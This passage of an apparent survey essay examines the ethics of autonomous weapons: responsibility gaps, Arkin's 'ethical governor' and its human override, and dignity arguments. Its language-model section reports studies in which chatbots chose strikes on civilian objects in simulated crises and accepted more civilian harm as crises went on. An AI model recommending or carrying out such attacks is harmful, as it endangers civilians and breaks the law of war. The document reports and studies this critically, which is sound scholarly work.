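Sparrow compares autonomous machines to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller think this comparison undermines his argument. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings by children whom the group abducted and armed. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it. This argument is convincing about Kony, but it relies on arming children being wrong to begin with. It applies less clearly to a commander who isn't negligent and sends a well-tested machine on a lawful mission.

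Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, tries to show that even this commander has enough control to be responsible. He counts her as controlling an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in those situations without the order. Suppose she tells an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. She controls whether there is a drone in the region that might bomb something, but not whether it bombs one particular truck, because in slightly different circumstances the same order would have led to an attack on another truck, or to no attack. Himmelreich calls the presence of such a drone a probabilistic outcome and argues that controlling it can make her responsible for taking the risk.

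Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer can't control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Since the killer has evil intentions and most commanders presumably don't, Himmelreich adds a second case. The head of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber, and the climber and one rescuer die. The team leader may have made the right decision, but she still has to explain why she took the risk, and she may owe someone an apology. A military commander can likewise foresee that a weapon will make some mistakes, especially if the armed forces have tested it and told her how often it fails.

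This is a good answer to the claim that the commander lacks any relevant control. Himmelreich accepts its drawback, which is that she is responsible for the risk but not for the particular bombing. Sparrow could object that the relatives wanted someone to answer for the decision to kill these men. But the relatives of people killed by a stray artillery shell want that too, and he accepts that the commander answers for those deaths. He resists the comparison because armies present autonomous weapons as "smart" and more reliable than ordinary ones, so he argues that their autonomy can't just be unpredictability. It must mean that the machine could choose otherwise in some stronger sense, which he admits "must remain somewhat mysterious". The third premise therefore has little support for any weapon that exists or that armies are likely to want.

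Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, and suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer in advance to accept "blank check" responsibility for the machines' actions. Sparrow worries about punishing officers for things they could not control, which is also what makes a moral crumple zone unfair. That worry is weaker if the officer has agreed. But consent doesn't make the officer guilty, just as an innocent man who offers to serve someone else's prison sentence is still innocent. The proposal makes more sense if the volunteer promises to investigate what happened, explain it and put it right as far as possible.

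### Does the machine decide anything?

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, thinks the argument depends on a confused picture of the machine as independent enough to excuse everyone else, yet not independent enough to be responsible itself. In his view, if the machine is a genuine agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and we may be wronging it when we reprogram it or make it fight for us. If it isn't, he argues, the people who built and used it are responsible for the harm, subject to the usual conditions of knowledge and control. If none of them could have foreseen the harm, the death was an accident like any other equipment failure. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he describes an autonomous weapon as a social institution in physical form, and he sees no moral difference between software and an office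 full of workers carrying out the rules.

Sparrow can answer that children are an exception to Robillard's rule, because a ten-year-old is an agent who acts for reasons but is not fully responsible. Although Himmelreich rejects Sparrow's conclusion, he too describes autonomous weapons as minimal agents that can decide things but cannot be responsible for them. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow suggested more cautiously that a machine might have enough agency, or a good enough imitation of it, to disrupt the link between the operator's intention and the result. Robillard's choice between two options is too simple as a general claim about agents. It is more persuasive about weapons whose goals come entirely from their programmers, since such weapons have little in common with a child.

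A reader commented on Robillard's post that even if responsible people always exist, the chain of programmers, trainers and officers may be too long for anyone to work out each person's share. Robillard fears that belief in a responsibility gap makes this problem worse by letting everyone in the chain assume that the machine's actions have nothing to do with them. Similarly, Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing risk is that commanders will treat the machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement.

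### Four kinds of responsibility

Some of this disagreement arises because "responsible" can mean deserving blame, being legally liable, having a duty to answer for what happened, or, for a state, having to answer under international law. Suppose Major Lind sends an autonomous drone to hunt tanks in a valley for two hours one night. In tests, 1 in 200 of its attacks hit something other than a military vehicle. The drone destroys a tractor and kills the farmer driving it.

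Whether anyone deserves blame depends on what they knew and did. If the test report included a warning that the drone confused tractors with tanks, and Lind sent it over farmland at harvest time, she is to blame. The manufacturer is to blame if it hid the problem. But if the tests were thorough and honest, the drone had never made this mistake before, and Lind had good reason to think the fields were empty, there may be nobody to blame. This can also happen when a human pilot makes a reasonable mistake.

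Criminal liability is harder to establish. To convict someone of causing an unlawful death, prosecutors also have to show intent, knowledge or recklessness, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains. Lind could be careless enough to deserve blame and still escape punishment. Prosecutors might turn to command responsibility, the doctrine that commanders answer for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and prevented. But *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a system acting at machine speed may produce no information that would alert a commander before the harm. The standard for soldiers who act on an AI recommendation is also unsettled in Australian doctrine, according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army forum.

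Compensation doesn't have to depend on proof of fault. Simpson and Müller note that a drug company may owe money to a patient who suffers a rare side effect, even if the company was right to sell the drug. Legislators could make the owners of autonomous weapons liable in the same way, so any gap in compensation exists because they have chosen to leave it open.

Lind has a duty to answer for the farmer's death even if she did nothing wrong. She can tell the family why she launched the drone and what precautions she took. She may be unable to tell them why it attacked the tractor because, as Matthias observed, people cannot directly read what a neural network has learned and have to infer it from tests. In that case, she would still owe the family an answer but could not give a satisfactory one. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes this problem from a public accountability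 gap, in which institutions give citizens no explanation, and from a gap in active responsibility, in which nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. Lind's unit would have a gap in active responsibility if it was nobody's job to read the test reports.

State responsibility is the kind least likely to be lost when a machine makes the attack decision. International law attributes the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, to the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* concludes that this covers the decision to authorise an autonomous attack, so the farmer's family would not have to show that Lind controlled the drone's every move. They would still have to show that the attack broke a rule. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make the state responsible, instead of an individual, in cases where nobody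 had criminal intent. The family may never get the information they need, since a state can hold all the evidence needed to establish its responsibility and disclose none of it at home. Governments have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, but this doesn't oblige them to publish an investigation.

Sparrow's first premise is about individuals, so a state can't fully satisfy it by paying compensation. But much of what he says the relatives are owed is an explanation, and an army can give one even when nobody deserves punishment. His argument is therefore strongest against weapons whose attacks nobody can explain.

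### Designing weapons so that someone can answer

The commander's responsibility depends partly on how predictable the weapon is. Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that she can remain responsible for a weapon she cannot contact after launch if she sets tight enough limits on where, when and what it attacks. His example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and ground vibrations, and cannot tell a tank from heavy farm machinery. The commander can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. Lind's case shows that such limits can fail, but they make a mistake less likely and give her a definite decision to defend.

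Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that go on learning in the field, which removes the clearest source of the responsibility gap that Matthias described. To meet this condition, engineers would need to freeze the software before testing and repeat the tests after every update. Otherwise, the machine Lind launched might have behaved differently from the one whose error rate she saw.

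Designers can also make sure that a weapon keeps the records investigators need. Fogarty could check the Vincennes crew's memories only because the ship had recorded its data. A useful record of Lind's attack would include the sensor data, the software version, the target profile, the limits she set and the test results she saw before launch. Sensor data would show what the drone detected but not necessarily why the software classified a tractor as a tank, so designers have a reason to prefer software with rules that people can inspect, if it performs well enough.

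Finally, before launching the weapon, the armed forces can name the person who will answer for it. This is probably the most workable version of what Champagne and Tonkens propose. The person named needs to have seen the test results and to have the authority to change the limits or refuse the mission, because a junior officer without that authority would only be a scapegoat.

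## Arkin's ethical governor: software meant to refuse unlawful attacks

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks engineers could build a weapon that won't commit the kind of crime Sparrow imagined. In 2009, after a research project funded by the US Army, he published a design for an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack before a robot carries it out and blocks the unlawful ones. He expects such a robot to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. If he is right, leaving these decisions to soldiers means accepting civilian deaths that an army could have prevented.

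### Why a machine might do better

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, starts from the fact that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, then plead self-defence. A robot could wait to see who gets out, even if that meant being destroyed. It would feel no anger or wish for revenge. It could combine data from more sensors than a person can follow, and it need not distort new information to fit what it expects, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done. Arkin adds that a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes.

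Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006). The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, and asked about battlefield ethics for the first time. The torture figures below come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and he quotes the other figures.

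| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to say so as those with low levels. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.

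These grim answers don't measure how often soldiers attack unlawfully. As Sara Wood's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (2007) explains, "mistreating" meant stealing from a noncombatant, hitting or kicking one, or damaging property without need. A governor on a drone's missiles would prevent none of these acts. According to the Sun Journal, the team also picked the units that had seen the most combat, so the percentages probably overstate the problem for the whole force. The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, said that the troops had not acted on their angry thoughts, which is hard to reconcile with the tenth who reported mistreatment. The survey supports Arkin's claim that anger weakens restraint, but it doesn't give an error rate that a machine would have to beat.

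Arkin concludes only that such machines are worth pursuing vigorously. Others argue that an army has a duty to use robots if they would achieve the same military end while wrongly killing fewer people. The philosopher Bradley Strawser has added a principle of unnecessary risk, under which a commander should not expose subordinates to lethal danger if a less risky means would do the job as well and as justly. Duncan MacIntosh argues that we have to accept people "biases and all", whereas we could make robots into unbiased enforcers of the law, so the values behind the rule of law require us to use them. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* stresses that the standard is low, since the machine only has to do better than the average soldier.

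### How the governor decides

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, name their software after the governor on a steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. One program flies the robot and proposes attacks. The governor sits between that program and the weapons. It works only if a human has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for the mission, and it then goes through these steps:

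1. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot holds fire and may move to get a better view.
2. It checks a list of prohibitions, which engineers have translated from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack and tells the commander why.
3. It checks a list of obligations taken from the mission's orders. Unless at least one of them requires the attack, the robot holds fire, even though nothing forbids shooting.
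4. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release points for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every option does too much harm for the importance of the target, the robot holds fire.

The third step makes the design stricter than the law, which generally lets soldiers attack a lawful target whether or not their orders require it.

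In one of the team's simulations, a drone patrols a fixed route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers inside a marked zone. It finds such a group at a funeral, and the flying program proposes an attack. The governor turns the sensor data into simple statements: the drone has identified the target, the target is inside the zone, and the target is close to a cultural landmark (the cemetery). One of the prohibitions covers any identified target near a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack at the second step and reports the reason.

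Arkin's team based this scenario on a real event from 2006, in which US forces saw Taliban fighters at a funeral and decided not to bomb them. The software only reached the same decision, and for a narrower reason, since the prohibition covers the cemetery and does not mention mourners. If the funeral had been in an open field, this rule would not have applied, and the mourners' safety would have depended on the estimate of civilian harm in the fourth step.

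A second simulation tests that estimate. An enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment block and a taxi. The governor tries different release points for a 500-pound bomb until it finds one that spares both buildings. It then allows the attack, even though the people in the taxi may still die. It relies on a table that grades targets from 1 to 5 by military importance. The table permits no civilian harm for a grade 1 target and up to a high level for a grade 5 target. Arkin's team made up these values for the demonstration, but any working version would need real ones.

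Proportionality has no agreed formula, so whoever fills in the table has to invent one. That person, who has never seen the taxi, decides in general terms how much civilian harm an attack on a convoy can justify. A human makes the judgement, but in an office, perhaps months before the attack. That judgement could still be better than an exhausted officer's guess, and others could inspect the table and argue about it.

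### Guilt scores and signatures

Arkin's team expected the governor to make mistakes, so they added an "ethical adaptor", which takes weapons away from a robot that causes more harm than it predicted. The adaptor keeps a score that the team call guilt, though they don't suggest that the robot feels anything. The score can only rise during a mission. As the score passes set thresholds, the adaptor switches off the most destructive weapons first, and at 100 it switches off all of them until people have reviewed what happened or an operator overrides it.

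In their example, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. Two noncombatants die and a civilian building is badly damaged. Each death counts for 1 point, exceeding the permitted level of casualties by one grade counts for 50, and exceeding the permitted structural damage by one grade counts for 25. The mission is of medium importance, so the adaptor multiplies the total by 0.75:

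0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The helicopter loses its bombs. It attacks a second target with missiles, kills more noncombatants than predicted, reaches 100 and loses everything else.

These numbers are also placeholders, but whoever sets the final values will be making many moral choices. The two deaths contribute only 1.5 points, and the rest of the score comes from exceeding the limits. A single casualty on the robot's own side counts as infinite. On a mission of high importance the multiplier falls to 0.5, so the same bombing would score 38.5 and the robot could do more unexpected harm before it lost its weapons. Still, disarming the robot after it does unexpected harm is safer than letting it continue.

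The last component, a "responsibility advisor", is meant to address Sparrow's problem. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes it as software that an operator must work through before launch. It checks her identity and the date of her training, shows her the mission's obligations one at a time with related news cases, and lists any prohibitions that have changed since she trained. She ticks each item and types her name to accept responsibility.

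The operator can stop an attack immediately without anyone else's approval. To force an attack that the governor has blocked, two people must read which rules they may be breaking and then send separate coded authorisations. The system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues say it may be wiser to leave out this kind of override.

The advisor would create a clear record of who accepted what. It could also make the operator a moral crumple zone, because an operator can tick every box without being able to predict what the robot will do. In the only test that Arkin's team reported in 2009, one of the experimenters played an untrained user and confirmed that the right warnings appeared, but the test did not show whether the warnings change anyone's behaviour. The Army had paid about $300,000 for three years of work on the whole project, and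 Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use it.

### Telling civilians from fighters

The governor's first step assumes that the hardest problem, identifying targets accurately, has been solved. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that this is "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though they expect machines to surpass people eventually. Until then, the governor's rules are only as reliable as the information they are applied to. If the sensors label a farmer with a spade as a soldier with a rifle, the governor will evaluate an attack on a soldier and may approve it. The team's claim that without the override their system could err only by holding fire is therefore true only if the robot never misidentifies what it sees.

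Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and the best-known spokesperson of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, doubts that machines can tell civilians from fighters. *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) quotes the campaign's statement that robots lack the judgement and grasp of context that the task requires. Better sensors could answer part of this objection, since a sharper camera will distinguish a spade from a rifle. But Additional Protocol I defines civilians only by what they are not, so there is no civilian shape or heat signature to detect. Whether a man carrying a rifle is a fighter, a guard or a shepherd may depend on what he intends and what his neighbours know about him. A machine could get better at inferring this, as people do with local experience, but no sensor measures it directly.

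Several of the advantages Arkin lists also don't require autonomy. A drone pilot in Nevada is in no danger from the people on her screen, so she too can hold fire and let the aircraft be lost. She can still be angry, careless or numbed by distance, and Arkin cites drone crews whom investigators blamed for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. But his software could help with these failings while leaving the decision to her. Arkin and colleagues suggest that when a person is firing the weapon, the system could warn her of a violation and require her to pull the trigger a second time to fire.

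This arrangement is a serious alternative to delegation. Suppose, as before, that human crews attack the wrong target in 20 of every 1,000 strikes, and that a governor catches half of those mistakes. Wrongful strikes fall to 10, and a person still decides on every attack. The benefit would shrink if crews checked less carefully because they trusted the software to catch their mistakes. But the argument from results supports removing the person only where she makes the outcome worse, or where the weapon has to act without her decision, for example because the enemy has jammed its radio link.

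### Rules, judgement and reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser, who proposed the principle of unnecessary risk, published two objections meant to hold however good the technology became. The first is that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if someone could write that judgement down as rules, and nobody can. They draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. The funeral in the open field is such a case. An engineer could add a rule about funerals, but it wouldn't cover the next unforeseen case, such as a wedding.

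Philosophical Disquisitions replies that programmers no longer have to write the rules, because a machine can learn from many examples. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* likewise accuses Purves, Jenkins and Strawser of relying on an outdated picture of AI. This reply is good, but Arkin kept learning software out of the ethical components so that people could read and correct the rules. A governor that learned its judgement from examples might handle the open field better, but it would lose that safeguard and bring back Matthias's problem that nobody can fully predict or inspect what the machine has learned.

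Even if moral judgement can't be codified, the argument from results still applies. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that critics see no reason to prefer a soldier with sound moral judgement over a machine if the soldier picks the wrong target four times as often.

In their second objection, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that even a machine whose decisions were as good as a person's could not act for the right reasons. They compare such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule but doesn't care about the people he might kill. Many people would be uneasy about sending an army of such soldiers to war, even if their conduct were flawless. Better technology would remove this objection only if it produced a machine that could care about reasons. The objection that killing by machine violates human dignity doesn't depend on error rates either.

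The comparison with the sociopath seems weaker for a machine like Arkin's. A sociopath acts for his own reasons instead of a soldier's, whereas the governor applies reasons that its designers and commanders chose. We can ask whether those people acted for the right reasons, just as we can with someone who fires a shell. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) answers the comparison differently, arguing that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal, so a machine that can't act for the wrong reasons is preferable to troops who are merely likely to act for the right ones.

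Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also concede that their objection is a strong reason against using these weapons, but not an absolute ban. They say it could be outweighed if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, which makes the dispute about results again.

The argument from results still has defenders. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing these weapons, even leaving aside cost and arms races, and that the case for a ban must outweigh them. James Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024) argues that the objection about reasons is unsound. Russia has also claimed at the UN talks that autonomous weapons bring humanitarian benefits.

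### Language models and the law of attack

Arkin's robots existed only in simulation. Researchers can now test large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models have learned from a great deal of legal and military writing without anyone coding it as rules. Armed forces want them mainly for decision support. In the Thunderforge project, for example, the Pentagon hired companies in 2025 to build a system that drafts operational plans.

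In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 choose military actions in 90 simulated multi-turn crises. All three models attacked civilian objects. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average score for expected civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. They had no fear or anger, so the escalation must have had another cause, and removing emotions is evidently not enough to produce restraint.

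Newer models do better, at least the large ones. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed and legal dilemmas such as human shields built in. When a legal constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6's recommendations complied with the law 92% of the time, and those of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, 31%. Models' recommendations were unlawful less often when the models had to reason step by step before answering.

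Neither study shows whether machines follow the law better than soldiers, because both compare models with one another. The best model's 8% violation rate doesn't apply to ordinary attacks either, because Li and colleagues chose legally difficult scenarios. Researchers could test the question directly by giving the same cases to trained officers, with the same time pressure and information, and having lawyers judge the answers without knowing who wrote them.

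The results are more worrying for autonomous weapons than for software at a headquarters. A planning staff can use a large model in a data centre and give it time to reason. A drone that has lost its radio link has to run a small or compressed model on board, and it may have to decide with incomplete information. Li and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply when they compressed the models or withheld information. The software would therefore be least reliable in the weapons for which autonomy is easiest to justify.

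## The Heyns report and the argument from human dignity

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accepted that a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh their objection to autonomous weapons. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, raised the possibility of an objection that nothing could outweigh. He was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who investigates unlawful killings. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) asked whether letting a machine decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong, even if the machine obeyed the law and saved lives overall. People who think it is usually appeal to human dignity, the idea that every person has a worth that others must respect, even when they may lawfully kill that person.

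### What Heyns claimed and asked for

Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, this was the first time governments had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum. He warned them of "mechanical slaughter" and asked for a "collective pause", not a permanent ban. He wanted each state to stop testing, producing, acquiring and using these weapons until there was an international framework for them, and he wanted a panel of experts to report within a year.

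Heyns took the case for autonomous weapons seriously, including Arkin's claim that robots could follow the law better than soldiers. He thought a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but a weapon that had to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

Heyns then asked whether any of this matters if machines should not make the decision to kill at all. He called this an overriding consideration, because if delegating the decision is wrong in principle, no level of technical competence can justify it. The objection also covers enemy fighters, whom the rules on civilian harm do not protect. He gave several reasons for thinking that delegation is wrong. A human being has to make the decision and take on the moral burden of each death. Societies let machines make line calls in sport but not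 decide court cases, and legal systems avoid trying people in their absence. Soldiers are capable of depravity, but they can also do better than the law's minimum standard, which a machine calibrated to that standard will not do.

The comparison with courts is the weakest of these. A trial exists to find out what the defendant did, and he is usually no danger to the judge. Soldiers may shoot an enemy without a hearing, even while he sleeps. Heyns therefore needs to explain why anyone owes an individual decision to a person whom the law already allows soldiers to kill.

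### A sentry on a riverbank

The dignity argument is easiest to examine in a case where the weapon makes no mistake. A commander sends a drone over a stretch of river for six hours, with a target profile that fits anyone carrying a rifle. Emil, a nineteen-year-old enemy sentry, is sitting on the bank with his rifle across his knees, writing a letter. There are no civilians for miles. The drone matches him to the profile and kills him.

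A sniper could lawfully have done the same. Defenders of the dignity argument think the drone wronged Emil in a way the sniper would not have, and they give three explanations: it reduced him to data, nobody considered whether he in particular should die, and nobody could have chosen to spare him.

Heyns said in a 2016 talk, which the ICRC quotes, that people targeted by machines become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". This draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat a person as a mere thing. Zając, a Polish philosopher who defends the weapons, replies that soldiers target one another as threats, not as things. He adds in *No Right To Mercy* (2020) that a machine has no life to protect, so it could take more risks to capture an enemy alive. He seems right that the sniper would also be shooting at a description, namely a man in the wrong uniform with a gun.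 A drone pilot might see Emil only as a patch of heat on a screen. Any difference must lie in what the sniper or the pilot can do with what they see.

For one thing, they can think about it. Heyns cites the philosopher Peter Asaro's view that killing without a human decision is inherently arbitrary. Zając objects that a process can't be arbitrary if it reliably gives the answers that experts in the law would give. That is true if "arbitrary" means erratic. But if a judge signs a guilty verdict without opening the file, because a program with an excellent record has recommended it, the defendant has a complaint even if the verdict is correct. Similarly, in Emil's case someone thought about the river and the target profile, but nobody thought about him. The ICRC points out that we could then explain what caused the attack (he matched the profile) but couldn't give a reason why he had to die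 in those circumstances.

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch goes further, holding that whoever takes a life must first understand its value and the significance of its loss. Zając answers that very few soldiers in history have met this standard, that nobody could check whether they had, and that an enemy has a right to be treated in a certain way but not to be thought of in a certain way. This is a good reply to Docherty, but it is less effective against the more modest demand that someone look at the facts about each target before the attack, a step that an army could require and record.

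### The freedom to hold fire

For the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, whose account the ICRC adopts, what matters is that a person can decide not to attack even when the target fits the description and the law permits it. This doesn't require the sniper to think deeply about Emil's worth. She might notice the letter and lower her rifle, whereas the drone will always fire if the data match.

An engineer could program the drone to spare anyone who is writing. The rule would be humane, but someone would have to think of it in advance, and it wouldn't protect a sentry who was singing. The engineer could also make the drone spare one person in twenty at random. This would save lives, but it would not be mercy, because nobody would have seen a reason to let those particular people live.

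Zając thinks the absence of mercy is the only valid dignity argument that doesn't just restate another objection, but he considers it much too weak to support a ban. His example is the Union general Ulysses S. Grant, who saw Confederate troops crowding over a bridge as they abandoned Richmond. Grant said that he "had not the heart" to turn his artillery on them and hoped to capture them soon. Over the next week those troops fought his men in some of the most desperate battles of the war, while Grant worried that they would escape and become guerrillas.

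A general can estimate such risks. A private who spares a sentry usually can't, and she risks the lives of comrades who have not agreed to it. Zając concludes that mercy by junior soldiers probably does more harm than good on average, but only if their side has a morally good aim. Many soldiers fight for bad causes, and the world may be better off if they sometimes hold fire. Leveringhaus's point therefore also applies to soldiers who refuse to fight in a war they believe is unjust. An army of machines would remove that obstacle. Zając accepts that this concern is serious, but he classes it as an argument from results.

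A sniper who is free to hold fire is also free to break the law, for example by murdering a prisoner, which was Arkin's reason for wanting machines. And if Emil had no right to mercy, it is hard to say that the drone violated his rights by not sparing him. Leveringhaus is right that delegation removes something valuable, but that loss has to be weighed against the lives that a more accurate weapon might save. His objection is therefore much less absolute than the one Heyns had in mind.

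### The Red Cross ethics study

In August 2017 the ICRC convened experts including Leveringhaus and Sparrow, and it published its conclusions the following year. The ICRC placed concerns about agency, dignity and responsibility above doubts about whether the technology works. It reasoned that nobody can predict how far the technology will improve, and that any claim about accuracy holds only for a particular weapon in a particular setting. It used "agency" to mean that people make the decision to use force, acting on their own intentions.

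The ICRC found these worries most acute for weapons that target people directly. When a ship's gun destroys an incoming missile, no one is killed because their body matched a profile. The ICRC also doubted that anyone could program a profile of an enemy combatant, since people can gain or lose protection within moments. But it accepted that tanks and aircraft have people inside them, so the same worries might limit weapons aimed at objects. In 2018 it said only that ethical concerns would "perhaps" rule out weapons aimed at people, a more cautious position than the ban it now supports. In a shorter summary, the ICRC suggested that the line between people and objects was already the ethical boundary in practice, because armed forces had generally used autonomy only against objects.

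For other weapons, the ICRC applied its test, which requires a close connection between the user's intention and the specific attack. Building the weapon and switching it on isn't enough to establish that connection. A human supervisor who can deactivate the weapon makes the connection closer, as do predictable software and tight limits on the weapon's use.

This test seems to measure agency and responsibility better than dignity. Emil's commander could have watched his post through a camera and then sent the drone there for ten minutes. The result would have been very close to what she intended, and she could have answered for it. But if her camera had shown only that the post was occupied, nobody would have considered Emil himself or been able to spare him once she had launched the drone. The ICRC also left open how close the connection must be, so two governments could accept the test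 and still disagree about almost every weapon.

### Do other weapons violate dignity too?

Several critics doubt that dignity gives us a reason to object to autonomous weapons in particular. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, supports a ban but advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) reviews the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher's arguments. Birnbacher thinks people often use the word "dignity" to express disgust without giving a reason, and he reserves it for violations of an individual's basic rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation. He accepts that autonomous weapons could violate the dignity of civilians who live in dread of them, but points out that remote-controlled drones and missiles can cause the same dread.

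Amanda Sharkey agrees and adds that nobody has settled what dignity means. Her example is KAIST, a South Korean university whose president responded to a threatened boycott by promising to do no research "counter to human dignity". The promise might have excluded all military research or hardly any. Her main reason for a ban is that machines can't reliably tell civilians from fighters or judge proportionality.

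Birnbacher says little about soldiers like Emil, because he thinks they know what war involves. Zając thinks this is a mistake, though he shares Birnbacher's conclusion. The law protects soldiers from treachery and needless suffering, so the way someone kills a soldier can wrong him even if the killing is permissible.

Artillery poses a harder problem for the dignity argument than dread does. A crew that shelled the riverbank would not know that Emil was there, so nobody would have deliberated about him, and the crew could not call back the shell if they found out about the letter. They would have chosen the place and time because they believed the enemy was there, but acting on that information is not a form of respect for Emil. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* describes the general difficulty that supporters of a ban have not agreed on a feature that all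 autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that always conflicts with dignity.

That demand is probably too strict. If autonomous drones share a moral fault with artillery shells, it is still a fault in the drones. Landmines share it too, and Heyns cites Asaro's view that giving power over life and death to something without morality was one of the reasons for banning them. But anyone who argues this way has to say how serious the fault is in ordinary artillery, which few of them want to ban.

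The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) raises a different puzzle, about a drone that can operate with or without a human decision. Only the operator would know whether she or the software had chosen the target, so nobody else could tell whether the strike had violated anyone's dignity. This is odd, but it doesn't defeat the dignity objection, because a defendant whose judge never opened the file has a legitimate complaint even if he never finds out.

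Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), try to explain what is special about autonomous weapons through what combatants owe one another. Under their "martial contract", soldiers give up their usual protection from attack, but only to other human combatants, so a commander who leaves the killing to a machine breaks the contract. This would explain why Emil has a complaint against the drone but not against the gunners, who are parties to the contract. The explanation works only if the drone, and not the commander, is attacking him. If Robillard is right that such a machine decides nothing, the commander attacked Emil with a complicated tool and kept to the contract. Conscripts might also object that they never agreed to any contract.

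Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, nevertheless want campaigners to put dignity first. Campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions succeeded partly by arguing that those weapons could not distinguish civilians from combatants. Applied to autonomous weapons, that argument implies that they become acceptable once they can make the distinction. An objection based on dignity would still apply. Koch, in *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics*, sees the same advantage, but warns that we can't observe dignity in people, which makes it difficult to show that a weapon has violated it. Rosert and Sauer are right that a permanent ban needs a reason that better technology can't remove, but this doesn't show that the dignity argument is sound.

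### Public conscience

Some people appeal to public opinion instead, because the Martens Clause refers to the dictates of public conscience. The ICRC collected several surveys, including a 2011 survey by Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos, a 2015 survey of 1,000 people in 49 countries by the Open Roboethics Initiative, and a 2017 survey of 11,500 people in 25 countries by the polling company Ipsos.

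| Survey | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Autonomous weapons | 81% against, 10% in favour |
| 2011 | Remote-controlled drones | 53% against, 35% in favour |
| 2015 | Banning all types of autonomous weapon | 67% in favour |
| 2015 | Using autonomous weapons for "offensive purposes" | 85% against |
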